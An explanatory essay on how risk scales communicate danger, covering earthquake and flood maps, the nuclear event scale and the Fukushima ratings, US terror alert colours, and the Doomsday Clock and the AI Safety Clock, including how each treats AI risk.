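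Waiting fifty years to test a map is impractical, so researchers compare current maps with historical records of shaking. Stein's group at Northwestern University spent ten years on this work and published its findings in May 2024. Maps from several countries all predicted more shaking than had been observed, whereas the Tohoku and Haiti earthquakes had seemed to show that maps predicted too little. The team traced the discrepancy to the equations that convert between the maps' predictions and the historical data, and found no systematic fault in the maps. Stein had expected serious problems but said there now seemed to be "no fundamental problem" with the maps (Northwestern University, *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred*, 2024).

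That is a notable change of view from a leading critic, but it concerns the method in general and doesn't guarantee that any one district is coloured correctly. The historical records are also not fully independent evidence, because mapmakers use past earthquakes to estimate future rates.

Flood scores should be much easier to test. Of 100,000 homes with a 1% yearly chance of flooding, about 4,900 should flood at least once in five years. Homes in one valley flood together, so the sample would have to cover many river basins. The test would also need reliable records of which homes had flooded. First Street and its critics could then settle much of their argument by counting the floods at each score level, using the scores as they stood at the start of the period.

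## The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale after Fukushima

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates events that have already happened or nearly happened, whereas flood scores and earthquake maps describe events that may happen. Officials can therefore usually settle on an INES level once they have enough measurements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed the scale in 1990 with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Several accidents in the 1980s had drawn international press attention, and governments wanted a scale comparable to those used for earthquakes.

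Within about a month, the INES rating of the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant rose from level 4 to level 5 and then to level 7, the highest. Chernobyl has the same rating, although it released roughly ten times as much radioactive material.

### Three grounds for a level

Levels 1 to 3 of INES are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Events without safety significance get level 0. The designers intended the scale to be logarithmic, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. According to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), raters judge an event on three grounds and use the highest level that results.

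The first ground is the effect on people and the environment. Raters judge smaller events by the radiation doses people received. For large accidents they also consider how much radioactive material escaped into the air, because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low even when a plant is wrecked. The second ground is the loss of barriers inside a major facility, for example when a reactor core melts but the containment building holds. The third is "defence in depth", the safeguards that should stop a fault from becoming an accident.

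| Level | Name | Release to the air (TBq, iodine-131 equivalent) | Examples of harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | – | Member of the public exposed above the annual legal limit |
| 2 | Incident | – | Worker exposed above the annual legal limit |
| 3 | Serious incident | – | Non-lethal radiation injury, such as a burn |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | tens to 500 | One death from radiation |
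| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | 500 to 5,000 | More than three deaths |
| 6 | Serious accident | 5,000 to 50,000 | More than thirty deaths |
| 7 | Major accident | above 50,000 | – |

A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion of them. Some substances do far more harm per becquerel than others, so raters convert everything to an equivalent amount of iodine-131. They multiply caesium-137 by 40 and plutonium-239 by 10,000, and they count noble gases as zero. One of the manual's worked examples is a reactor fire that released 500 to 700 TBq of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 TBq of caesium-137:

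- lowest estimate: 500 + (20 × 40) = 1,300 TBq
- highest estimate: 700 + (40 × 40) = 2,300 TBq

Both totals fall in the band for level 5, so the uncertainty does not affect the rating.

The description of each level as "about ten times" as severe as the one below is best read as a design aim. The release bands rise tenfold from level to level, but the numbers of deaths don't. The three grounds also have no common unit, so nobody can check whether one radiation death is as severe as a release of 100 TBq.

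### How a near miss gets a level

Most faults at nuclear plants harm nobody. If raters considered only harm, they would put all of these faults at level 0, and the public could not tell a trivial fault from one that left only one safeguard working. The third ground lets raters assign a level above 0 to a near miss, an event that did little harm but in which safeguards failed. Cynthia Jones of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in Scientific American's *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown?* that this ground concerns how the safety provisions worked and how close the event came to causing a problem.

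For an operating reactor, raters consider how badly the safeguards were degraded and whether any event required them to work. If none did, raters consider how likely such an event was. For a reactor that is shut down, and for most other nuclear facilities, they identify the worst accident that could follow if every safeguard failed, then count the independent layers of protection that remained. They can raise the rating by one level if a single cause disabled several safeguards, or if procedures or the safety culture were poor.

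Suppose a cooling pump fails at each of two pools of used nuclear fuel. The first pool has three other independent means of cooling, and the second has one. The water is equally warm in both and no radiation escapes, but the second failure can get a higher level on the scale because it came closer to an accident.

The tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi also disabled cooling at three reactors at Fukushima Daini, a separate plant about 12 kilometres to the south. Workers restored cooling before the fuel melted. *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5* (Dalton, 2011) reports that the three Daini reactors received a provisional level 3 rating on 18 March 2011.

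A near miss can be rated no higher than level 3, and it can reach level 3 only where the worst possible accident would be level 5 or above. The cap keeps events that harmed nobody out of the "accident" levels, but it groups very different events together. In another of the manual's examples, an industrial radiation source severely burned a worker's hand, and that event is also rated level 3. Someone who hears only "level 3" can't tell whether a worker's hand was burned or a reactor nearly melted. Risk analysts use the term "range compression" for giving the same level to risks that differ greatly in size.

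Counting safety layers also works only if the layers fail independently. At Daiichi, the earthquake cut off outside power, the tsunami flooded the diesel generators, and the batteries ran out within hours. A count of the plant's power supplies the day before would have looked reassuring. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* criticises the industry's usual method of estimating accident risk for underrating cascading incidents like this one. INES allows for a shared cause by adding one level, which seems a small correction when one tsunami can disable several safeguards.

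### The Fukushima ratings

On 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) gave the accident at Fukushima Daiichi's unit 1 a provisional rating of level 4. The IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) records the later ratings. On 18 March the Japanese authorities rated the core damage at units 1, 2 and 3 separately, all at level 5, and the loss of cooling at unit 4's fuel pool at level 3. On 12 April NISA treated units 1 to 3 as a single event and gave it a provisional rating of level 7.

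*The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), the IAEA's guidance on communicating ratings, reconstructs what raters could have known at the start.

| Ground | Possible levels in the first days | What raters knew |
|---|---|---|
| People and environment | 0 to 7 | Size of the release unknown |
| Barriers inside the plant | 0 to 5 | Extent of core melting unknown |
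| Safeguards | 3 | All cooling lost |
| Overall | 3 to 7 | |

The initial level 4 was thus a guess among five possible levels. The guidance suggests that an authority in this position could say "at least level 3", and "at least level 5" once it knows that a core has melted. Core damage alone cannot justify more than level 5, the rating Japan gave on 18 March. A higher rating required an estimate of how much radioactive material had escaped.

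That estimate took several more weeks. A briefing by Japan's industry ministry, METI (2011), explains that the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization analysed the state of the reactors and that NISA used the results in a trial calculation of the release. NucNet's *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7* (2011) gives NISA's figures as 130,000 TBq of iodine-131 and 6,100 TBq of caesium-137:

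130,000 + (6,100 × 40) = 374,000 TBq

NISA published this as 370,000. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government panel, put the total at 630,000.

These totals are easy to misreport. KUNC's *Fukushima vs Chernobyl still not equal* (2011), an American public radio story, described the published, weighted total of 370,000 TBq as the amount of iodine and caesium released. The unweighted amount was about 136,000 TBq. Caesium made up less than 5% of the unweighted amount but about two-thirds of the weighted total.

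NISA estimated that the three reactors released 370,000 TBq between them, so at least one must have released about 123,000 TBq or more. That is over twice the boundary for level 7, so on this estimate at least one reactor would have reached level 7 alone. Wikipedia's *International Nuclear Event Scale* is therefore wrong to attribute the jump to merging the three units into one event.

### What the top level hides

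The INES manual defines level 7 as a release of "more than several tens of thousands" of terabecquerels (TBq). The wording is deliberately vague because early estimates of a release are rough, but the manual suggests 50,000 TBq as a working boundary. The specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) listed Chernobyl's release as 5.2 million TBq alongside the two Japanese estimates. The last column below shows where each estimate would fall if INES continued upwards in tenfold steps, with level 8 starting at 500,000 TBq and level 9 at 5 million.

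| | Release (TBq, iodine-131 equivalent) | Multiple of level 7 boundary | Level without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, NISA | 370,000 | 7 | 7 |
| Fukushima, Nuclear Safety Commission | 630,000 | 13 | 8 |
| Chernobyl | 5,200,000 | 104 | 9 |

The Japanese estimates of Fukushima's release are 7% and 12% of Chernobyl's, consistent with NISA's statement that it was about 10%. Lower on the scale, a tenfold difference would separate the two accidents by one level, but both are rated 7 because the scale has no higher level.

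Extra levels would have shown that Chernobyl was worse, but they would also have created new boundaries to argue over. The two Japanese bodies would have disagreed about whether Fukushima was level 7 or level 8.

### How the press read level 7

UN News' *Recent nuclear accident on par with Chernobyl, Japanese officials tell UN agency* (2011) quoted the IAEA's Denis Flory, who told reporters in Vienna on 12 April that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. Kyodo News' *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* (2011) likewise put the shared level in its headline and the 10% figure in the text. KUNC's headline made the opposite point, and Discover's *Fukushima and Chernobyl* described the two as very different disasters. Reporters mostly had the right figure, but a reader who saw only the headlines could easily have missed it.

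Even official material encouraged the comparison with Chernobyl. *International Nuclear Event Scale (INES)*, a reference document from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, describes Fukushima's rating as equivalent to Chernobyl's. The ratings are the same, but the description omits the difference in size between the two accidents.

People could also take a higher rating to mean that the plant was getting worse. KUNC reported that the higher rating was based on new data on releases early in the crisis. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) warned that many people might misunderstand the new rating, and stressed that conditions at the plant had not changed and radiation around it was gradually falling. Yet *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011), in the trade publication World Nuclear News, attributed the rating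 to the "ongoing radiological release". Jeff Merrifield, a former US nuclear regulator, wrote two weeks later that the announcement had heightened international concern that things could get worse (Merrifield (2011), in *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?*).

On 11 April the Japanese government announced new evacuation areas more than 20 kilometres from the plant, in places where people might receive over 20 millisieverts of radiation in the following year. It based the decision on those projected doses, but people who heard about the evacuations and the level 7 rating within a day of each other could reasonably have assumed that one had caused the other.

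Headlines and experts' worries are evidence of what people were told, but only indirect evidence of what they understood. Most people probably did not know the scale well. *Nuclear Event Rating Scale Revamped*, a Live Science article written before the accident, said that INES was not yet well known even to experts. The IAEA acknowledged in its 2014 guidance that national journalists seldom attend briefings on the scale unless they expect an interesting headline.

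The guidance recommends telling the public each time that INES has seven levels and that 7 is the highest. This explains the scale alongside the rating. In Budescu's experiments on the IPCC's likelihood phrases, putting the explanation next to the phrase worked better than putting it in a separate table. The reminder helps people put a level 3 event in perspective, but for a level 7 event it is likely to strengthen the impression that nothing could be worse.

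### Who rates, and how soon

Countries use INES voluntarily and rate events on their own territory, according to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. A government that rates its own accident has reasons to prefer a low level, since it may have licensed the plant and may be liable for the damage. The IAEA has an expert advisory committee on the scale, but the committee does not issue authoritative ratings of events as they occur.

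The IAEA argues that countries should rate their own accidents because only the organisations managing an accident have detailed information about the plant and the release. It asks other countries not to offer opinions on the level and supplies a standard statement for them to use. Within a country, it considers it good practice for the plant's operator to propose a level and the regulator to agree to it. It acknowledges that the operator may know the most about an event but be the least trusted to rate it.

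This argument is reasonable for the first days of an emergency, when a dozen competing ratings would confuse people. It is much weaker a year later, when outside experts could review the evidence without distracting anyone from the response. Japan itself raised Fukushima's rating to the maximum, so the case doesn't settle whether governments underrate their own accidents. But Japan did this 32 days after the tsunami, and most of the release had happened in the early days.

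The delay reflects a conflict in INES between rating events quickly and rating them with sufficient information. The manual describes the scale as a tool for promptly communicating the significance of events and encourages countries to share ratings internationally within 24 hours if possible. But under the 2014 guidance, raters work in hindsight, once they have sufficient information. A severe accident can cut power to the instruments that supply this information, as it did at Daiichi, so the ratings people most want may be the hardest to produce.

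The IAEA tries to reconcile the two aims with provisional ratings, ranges and "at least" statements. It also warns that frequent changes may make the authorities appear to have lost control, and it wants a final rating within six months if possible. In the vaccine study by Batteux and colleagues, admitting uncertainty early limited the later loss of trust, which gives some support to stating a range early. But "at least level 3" gives only the bottom of the range, and during the first days at Fukushima people might also have wanted to know that level 7 was possible.

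Both the manual and the later guidance reject INES as a basis for emergency decisions. Evacuation depends on the weather, the number of people nearby and the state of the roads, none of which affects the INES level. The IAEA also tells countries not to use ratings to compare the safety of plants or nations. Minor events are reported differently from place to place, and serious ones are too rare for useful statistics. Staff may also argue that an event should be rated level 0 if their company's bonus depends on having few level 1 events.

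The IAEA explains the cap at level 7 but leaves the scale as it is. It suggests telling the public that levels 6 and 7 depend only on how much radioactive material escaped, and that both level 7 accidents were far above the threshold. How much harm people suffer then depends on wind, population and protective measures, so level 7 does not mean that many people will die of cancer. This answer is accurate, but people have to set aside much of what they would naturally take "major accident" to mean in order to accept it.

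### A magnitude scale for nuclear accidents

The geophysicist David Smythe proposed removing the ceiling. Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, calls INES "not fit for purpose" and describes the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale that he designed in the summer of 2011 and published that December. He is a hostile critic who regards the IAEA as essentially a trade association for nuclear power, but his proposal can be judged separately. Wikipedia gives his formula as

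M = log10(20 × R)

where R is the release to the atmosphere in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. With the figures above:

- Level 7 boundary: log10(20 × 50,000) = 6.0
- Fukushima, NISA: log10(20 × 370,000) ≈ 6.9
- Fukushima, Nuclear Safety Commission: log10(20 × 630,000) ≈ 7.1
- Chernobyl: log10(20 × 5,200,000) ≈ 8.0

Chernobyl rates about one unit higher than Fukushima on the magnitude scale, as expected for a tenfold difference. The scale has no upper limit, so it could rate an even larger accident. It is also continuous, so doubling the estimate of a release raises the magnitude by 0.3, whereas on INES the same revision could either change the level or leave it the same.

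The formula's whole-number magnitudes fall on the INES release boundaries, but each is one lower than the INES level that starts there, so a magnitude of 6.3 corresponds to INES level 7. People used to INES could easily mistake a major accident for a smaller one.

A larger drawback is that the magnitude scale covers only releases to the air. A near miss releases nothing, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the events at Fukushima Daini would have no rating. The formula also does not suit a case in the manual that INES rates as level 5, in which two people took home the radioactive source from an abandoned radiotherapy machine and broke it open, and four people died. In the first days at Daiichi, officials could not have calculated a magnitude, although they could have said "at least level 3".

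The decimal point can also suggest more precision than the data support. Smythe (2011), in *Appendix*, assigns magnitude 7.3 to the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, but the estimates he cites run from 74,000 to 1,850,000 TBq, or from 6.2 to 7.6, so the magnitude would need an error range. The IAEA's manual has a worked example that closely resembles Kyshtym, with 1,000 TBq of strontium-90 (weighted by 20) and 13 TBq of caesium-137. The weighted total is 20,520 TBq, which is level 6 on INES and only 5.6 on Smythe's scale. The highest estimate is ninety times the manual's figure, probably in part because the two figures measure different things. One may include all the radioactivity that left the tank, and the other only the part that drifted away, weighted for harm.

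Regulators could use both scales, keeping INES levels for near misses and early statements and publishing a magnitude range once they had estimated a release. For Fukushima, they would have published "level 7, magnitude 6.9 to 7.1", compared with a magnitude of 8.0 for Chernobyl.

### INES in 2025 and 2026

The IAEA has so far revised its advice on using the scale more than the scale itself. Its 2014 guidance clarified how to rate events involving several reactors on one site, which had caused confusion at Fukushima. Raters should give one rating based on the combined releases from all the units, but judge damage inside each unit separately. In April 2018, more than 70 participants from 51 countries and two international organisations reviewed a draft of a new manual. The draft included updated technical data and a chapter on public communication, which the IAEA added because press officers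 had found the scale hard to use (IAEA, 2018).

In July 2026 the website of Australia's radiation regulator still described the 2008 edition as the current manual (ARPANSA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*), although a national web page can be out of date. The number of countries with officers responsible for INES grew from more than 60 when the IAEA published that edition to almost 80 by 2024.

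## Terror alert colours and the Doomsday Clock

The officials who set the US terror alert between 2002 and 2011 weighed the evidence and announced a level that outsiders could not recalculate. The experts who set the Doomsday Clock do the same. Neither group has had a table like the one in INES, which regulators can use to rate a nuclear accident once they can estimate how much radioactive material escaped.

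### Five colours without criteria

Tom Ridge, director of the White House Office of Homeland Security, announced the Homeland Security Advisory System on 12 March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September. The system used a standard scale of five colours and was meant to address complaints that the government's warnings since the attacks had been too vague.

| Colour | Label | Use |
|---|---|---|
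| Green | Low | Never |
| Blue | Guarded | Never |
| Yellow | Elevated | Usual national level |
| Orange | High | Eight times by mid-2007 |
| Red | Severe | Once, for flights from Britain in August 2006 |

The Homeland Security Council authorised the alerts. Its members included the president, the vice president, several cabinet secretaries and the heads of the FBI and CIA, and they did not always agree. Ridge said in 2005 that some people had been "really aggressive" about raising the level when his department saw no good reason to.

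The presidential directive that created the system defined risk as both the probability of an attack and its gravity, but did not explain what made a risk "high" or "severe". The political scientists Shapiro and Cohen point out in *Color Bind* (2007) that a government plan from January 2001 had described in detail what intelligence would trigger each alert level, so published criteria were possible. The American Psychological Association objected in 2002 that people interpret words like "high" differently, as Budescu later found with the IPCC's phrases. It also wanted the government to separate likelihood from severity, so that yellow might mean a low probability of a very serious attack.

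The national level moved only between yellow and orange, never down to blue or green. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes the system as one that "essentially defaults" to yellow. The most likely reason is that officials feared blame. If terrorists had struck a week after an official lowered the level to blue, the public would have held that official responsible, whereas leaving it at yellow had almost no downside.

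Officials were also reluctant to use the top of the scale. In February 2003 they lowered the level from orange to yellow, partly so that they could raise it again when the Iraq war began without going to red. An unnamed official told reporters that red would mean closing public facilities and could cause panic. In practice, this left only two usable levels out of five. The magazine GOOD also criticised the chart because its five equal boxes suggested that each step up called for the same increase in fear.

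The alert levels stopped changing after August 2006. That month, the Department of Homeland Security put flights from Britain on red when British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners, then lowered the aviation sector to orange. Associated Press (2009) reported no change in the three years since, and the department's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still showed yellow for the country and orange for airlines in November 2010.

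### What people did about the colours

In a March 2003 poll, 73% of Americans could name the current alert level. In other polls from around that time, 57% thought the system provided useful information, and only 9% had changed their daily routines because of an alert. Shapiro and Cohen cite three separate surveys of different people for these figures, but the gap between knowing the level and acting on it is too large for that to matter much.

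The 9% is less damning than it looks, because the government had asked the public to do so little. When it raised the level over the 2003 holiday season, it advised people to go ahead with their trips. Kenneth Allen, who ran a group that campaigned for better public warnings, told Congress that this advice undermined the alert, because people would wonder why they should change nothing if the threat was serious. In *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), the Department of Homeland Security advised everyone to prepare an emergency kit, make a family plan and report suspicious activity, all of which is reasonable at any level. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (2009) that alerts of this kind do harm, because a vague feeling of dread with nothing to do about it leads to short-term fear and long-term apathy.

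In August 2004, three months before a presidential election, 40% of the public also believed that politics fully or partly motivated increases in the alert level. President Bush's approval rating rose by an average of about 3 points after each increase. A president could therefore benefit from an alert, but this doesn't show that anyone issued one for that reason. Without published criteria, the department had no good way to answer the accusation.

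In September 2003 the Department of Homeland Security decided to raise the alert level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack in the United States. It broke this rule, the only one it had announced, after the London bombings of July 2005, when it raised the level for public transport to orange even though its secretary, Michael Chertoff, said there was no such evidence. It lowered the level a month later because it knew of no specific threat, although it had not known of one when it raised the level either.

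### How alerts use up trust

Alert fatigue is the tendency of people to respond less and less to repeated alerts when nothing seems to follow. Shapiro and Cohen explain it with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(attack given alert) = P(alert given attack) × P(attack) / P(alert)

The last term includes false alarms. Suppose people put the chance of an attack in any month at 1%, and expect the government to issue an alert before 80% of attacks. If they think it also issues alerts in 2% of quiet months, an alert raises their estimate to 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0198), or about 29%. After several alerts with no attack, they may decide that the government issues alerts in 10% of quiet months. The next alert raises their estimate to only about 7%.

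Each city also has to consider its own chance of being the target. If an attack is equally likely to hit any city covered by the alert, that chance is the figure above divided by the number of cities.

| Who gets the alert | Chance for each city, trusted system | Chance for each city, distrusted system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cities | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| 3 cities | 10% | 2.5% |

In this example, a narrow alert from a government that people distrust gives a city more reason to act than a nationwide alert from one they trust. The department issued a narrower alert in August 2004, when it limited the orange level to financial institutions in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington. The Transparency Policy Project lists the buildings the department named, including the World Bank headquarters.

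Shapiro and Cohen nevertheless think that trust is a better basis for alerts than detail. Detailed warnings can expose the source of the intelligence. They can also reassure people they leave out, much as the hurricane cone reassures people just outside it. Terrorists can also read the warning and choose another target. The group that bombed Bali in 2002 had first planned to attack the US embassy in Jakarta, but switched to easier targets after finding the embassy well guarded.

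Public trust in terror alerts is hard to keep because people can't tell an alert that prevented an attack from a false alarm. None of the eight orange alerts up to mid-2007 ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell, so people had almost no way to judge whether the alerts had been worthwhile.

The evidence of fatigue is mostly anecdotal but consistent. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert, in September 2002, and did nothing comparable during later ones. Utah raised its own alert level for the first alert but stayed at yellow for later ones. When the department finally used red in 2006, New York's five main newspapers ran 24 stories over five days containing the words "terror" and "alert", and only six mentioned the colours. Cost may explain some of the decline, because the federal government reimbursed only certain places, and only for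 part of their extra spending, so a police chief could have believed an alert and still been unable to afford the overtime.

### The case for a signal to agencies

The system's defenders can reply that ordinary citizens were never its main audience. The directive bound only federal departments, and the Heritage Foundation described the colours as levels of national preparedness. About half of the measures the directive listed for orange and red were meant to limit the damage from an attack, such as staffing emergency centres and testing communications. On this view, it hardly matters that 91% of people carried on as normal, as long as the emergency services got ready. Even Shapiro and Cohen concede that the colours gave federal, state and local agencies a common language for their plans.

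Many agencies didn't know what to do either. The designers had expected them to spend a year working out their own measures for each level, but most had more urgent work and never did. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that even federal agencies could not decide how to respond to alerts without more specific information. Two large national exercises, in 2003 and 2005, found confusion about what each agency should do at red. One city planned to evacuate into a neighbouring state but had not told that state, which planned to close its highways during a red alert.

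France had a better colour-coded system, in which each level was part of a security plan and required particular actions, such as replacing rubbish bins with plastic bags. The US government has no power to order states and companies to take such actions. Shapiro and Cohen therefore proposed that it agree with them in advance on a list of measures and on how strong the evidence must be to request each one. Managers asked to double the guards at a factory would then know roughly how serious the intelligence was without seeing it.

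### The 2009 review and the replacement

In 2009 the new homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, had a task force of 17 Democrats, Republicans and security specialists review the system. The task force found that a terrorism advisory system had "enduring merit" for both the public and institutions, but recommended cutting the levels from five to three (*Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System*, 2009). Its members could not agree on whether to keep the colours (Government Technology, *Revising the Homeland Security Color Coded Warning System*), but all agreed that if the system stayed, it needed reforms to restore public confidence (The Christian Science Monitor, *Panel to Homeland Security*).

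Seven years after its launch, the system had no staff dedicated to running it in a crisis. In passages reproduced by Security Debrief, the task force asked for criteria for changing the level, a procedure for applying them to new intelligence, and another for giving the public the supporting information. Critics had asked for similar measures in 2002. According to BanderasNews (2009), many of the people who sent comments thought the system was only about airports, which is understandable because the aviation level was the one travellers kept hearing about.

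Napolitano replaced the colours in 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which had two levels, "elevated" and "imminent". Its alerts included an end date and advice on what to do. Mayer (2015), in *Back to the future on security alerts*, recalls that the old levels had been too hard to tell apart. The new design addressed most of the complaints, but the department issued no alerts for years. Grossman (2015), in *The Problem of Warning*, described the system that May as silent since its inception. In December 2015 the department added a third format, a bulletin for general trends rather than specific threats.

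A strict threshold prevents fatigue, but when there is no alert, the public cannot tell whether the threat is low or the threshold is too high. Some critics doubt that any scale could have done much better. David Schanzer, quoted in *Colors of incompetency at homeland security*, contrasts terrorism with forest fires, whose danger officials can calculate from how dry the brush is. Officials have little idea where or when terrorists will strike, or even when an attack has become more likely. This is a good argument against a single national colour, but a weaker one against alerts about particular threats, which require only that officials sometimes learn something useful.

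### How the Doomsday Clock moves

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947 as a picture of how close humanity is to destroying itself, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The Clock has never been part of an emergency system. Researchers who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the magazine with their allies in 1945. Its editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, set the Clock himself until he died in 1973, after which a board of experts took over.

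Today that board, the Science and Security Board, sets the Clock every year in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The Bulletin's president, Alexandra Bell, told a Bulgarian news agency that the setting is based on an analysis of nuclear risk, climate change, biosecurity and disruptive technologies (*Часовникът на Страшния съд* (2026)). The board publishes its reasons in each area, but its 2026 statement contains no scores or weights for converting them into a time.

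| Year | Time to midnight | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First setting |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial ban on nuclear tests |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Breakdown of talks between the superpowers |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions and climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | First setting in seconds |
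| 2025 | 89 seconds | |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Closest so far |

### AI in the January 2026 setting

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) attributes the clock's latest move mainly to a failure of leadership. Before discussing AI, it describes three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, record carbon dioxide levels and the possible creation of "mirror life", synthetic bacteria that normal biological defences might not stop.

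The board treats AI largely as something that makes the other dangers worse. It worries that people could use AI to design new pathogens, that armed forces are adopting it, and that it will flood public debate with falsehoods. The board also criticises the Trump administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety. The longer chapter, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), is most specific about nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use them, but that AI might become part of the systems that advise that human. The board replies that relying too heavily on a system nobody can inspect could be dangerous even with a person in charge. Neither text discusses an AI system escaping human control, the possibility that most concerns many AI safety researchers.

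News reports sometimes gave AI a larger part. The headline of Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) listed "unregulated AI" first, ahead of mirror life, and did not mention nuclear weapons. Nobody can tell whether that was a fair summary, because the board does not divide the four seconds among the dangers. The nuclear treaty could account for all four, or AI could have moved the clock forward while something else moved it back.

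Some people close to the Clock sound more alarmed about AI than the January statement. In September 2026 Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist who belongs to the Bulletin, called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared it to the Manhattan Project, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026).

### What a second stands for

The Doomsday Clock's minutes to midnight are not a real unit of measurement, although they look like one. Nobody expects a catastrophe within 85 seconds, and the board does not convert the setting into a probability. Descriptions of midnight also vary. The University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) describes the setting as the time humanity has left to avert a global catastrophe. The Daily Beast's *Doomsday Clock Inches Closer to Midnight Than Ever Before* (2026) describes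 midnight as a point of extreme danger rather than an actual apocalypse. It also calls the setting a "harrowing calculation", although the board has published no calculation.

The Clock is therefore best read as an ordinal scale with very fine markings. The four-second move cut the remaining time by about 4.5%, but the statement gives no reason to think that the danger rose by 4.5%, or that the board could detect such a change. A group choosing among five levels each January would probably have left the level unchanged.

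The Clock also has little room left to show rising danger. Its hand moved by five minutes in 1963, but it is now too close to midnight to move that far towards it. According to Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin switched from minutes to seconds to reflect rapid global changes. The switch also allowed the Bulletin to move the hand in smaller steps. If the danger doubled next year, the board would have to choose between a large move that left little room to show anything worse and a small one that understated the change. US officials faced a similar choice in 2003, when they lowered the terror alert to avoid having to go to red.

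Comparisons across decades are weaker still. Angus, in *85 Seconds to Disaster*, compares today's setting with the seven minutes shown during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and points out that the Clock was never as close to midnight during the Cold War as it is now. Many historians consider that crisis the nearest the world has come to nuclear war. But it lasted thirteen days, and the Clock did not move until the following year, when it moved away from midnight. The people who set the Clock have changed since then, and so have the dangers they count, which in 1962 were essentially nuclear. In her Bulgarian interview, Bell said that nuclear risk was higher than at any time since the end of the Cold War, which is a more modest claim than the Clock's record setting suggests. The record must therefore also reflect the newer dangers or a change in how the board judges.

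The Bulletin answers such objections by calling the Clock a metaphor, meant to remind people of dangers they can still reduce and get them talking. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to convert seconds into percentages, but a less convincing defence of a four-second move, because a metaphor does not need that much precision. Still, the seconds give reporters a new number every January, and a statement on nuclear treaties and mirror life would probably get much less attention without one. Holz's remarks in September fit the aim of getting people talking. When an interviewer mentioned that some researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 10%, he was pleased that people could finally discuss such risks worldwide.

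Attention to the Clock does not necessarily lead to action, however. In its 2026 statement, the board complains that major countries became more aggressive after the previous year's warning. The board names steps governments could take, including talks between the United States, Russia and China on military uses of AI, and urges citizens to demand them. This is more guidance than the terror alerts offered at first, but it leaves most readers with little to do themselves. If Schneier is right that alerts without instructions produce apathy, repeatedly setting the Clock closer to midnight than ever before could do the same. Researchers could test this by giving some people the board's reasons alone and others the same reasons with the Clock, then comparing how worried they are and whether they do anything about it weeks later.

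### The AI Safety Clock

In September 2024, IMD, a business school in Switzerland, launched the *AI Safety Clock*, which applies the Doomsday Clock's format to AI alone. IMD credits the Doomsday Clock as the inspiration and praises it for raising awareness of nuclear risks. Midnight on IMD's clock is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning a very capable AI system acting without human oversight, could do significant harm.

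| Date | Time to midnight | Move |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 minutes | |
| December 2024 | 26 minutes | 3 minutes |
| By May 2025 | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |
| September 2025 | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| March 2026 | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |

The setting was still 18 minutes in early September 2026. Every move so far has been towards midnight. IMD (2024) attributed the first move to advances in AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and open-source models, and to closer ties between AI companies and the defence sector. IMD (2025) called the four-minute move the largest since the launch and linked it to the use of AI in weapons and the spread of agents.

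IMD assesses how well AI systems reason (sophistication), how far they operate without people (autonomy) and how much they can do in the physical world (execution). It also considers regulation and AI developers' safety policies, which might move the hand back. The team uses a "proprietary dashboard" to follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and combines this with its own research and expert opinion. Michael Wade, the professor who leads the project, also describes four phases of risk, from low to critical, according to the Indonesian magazine InfoKomputer.

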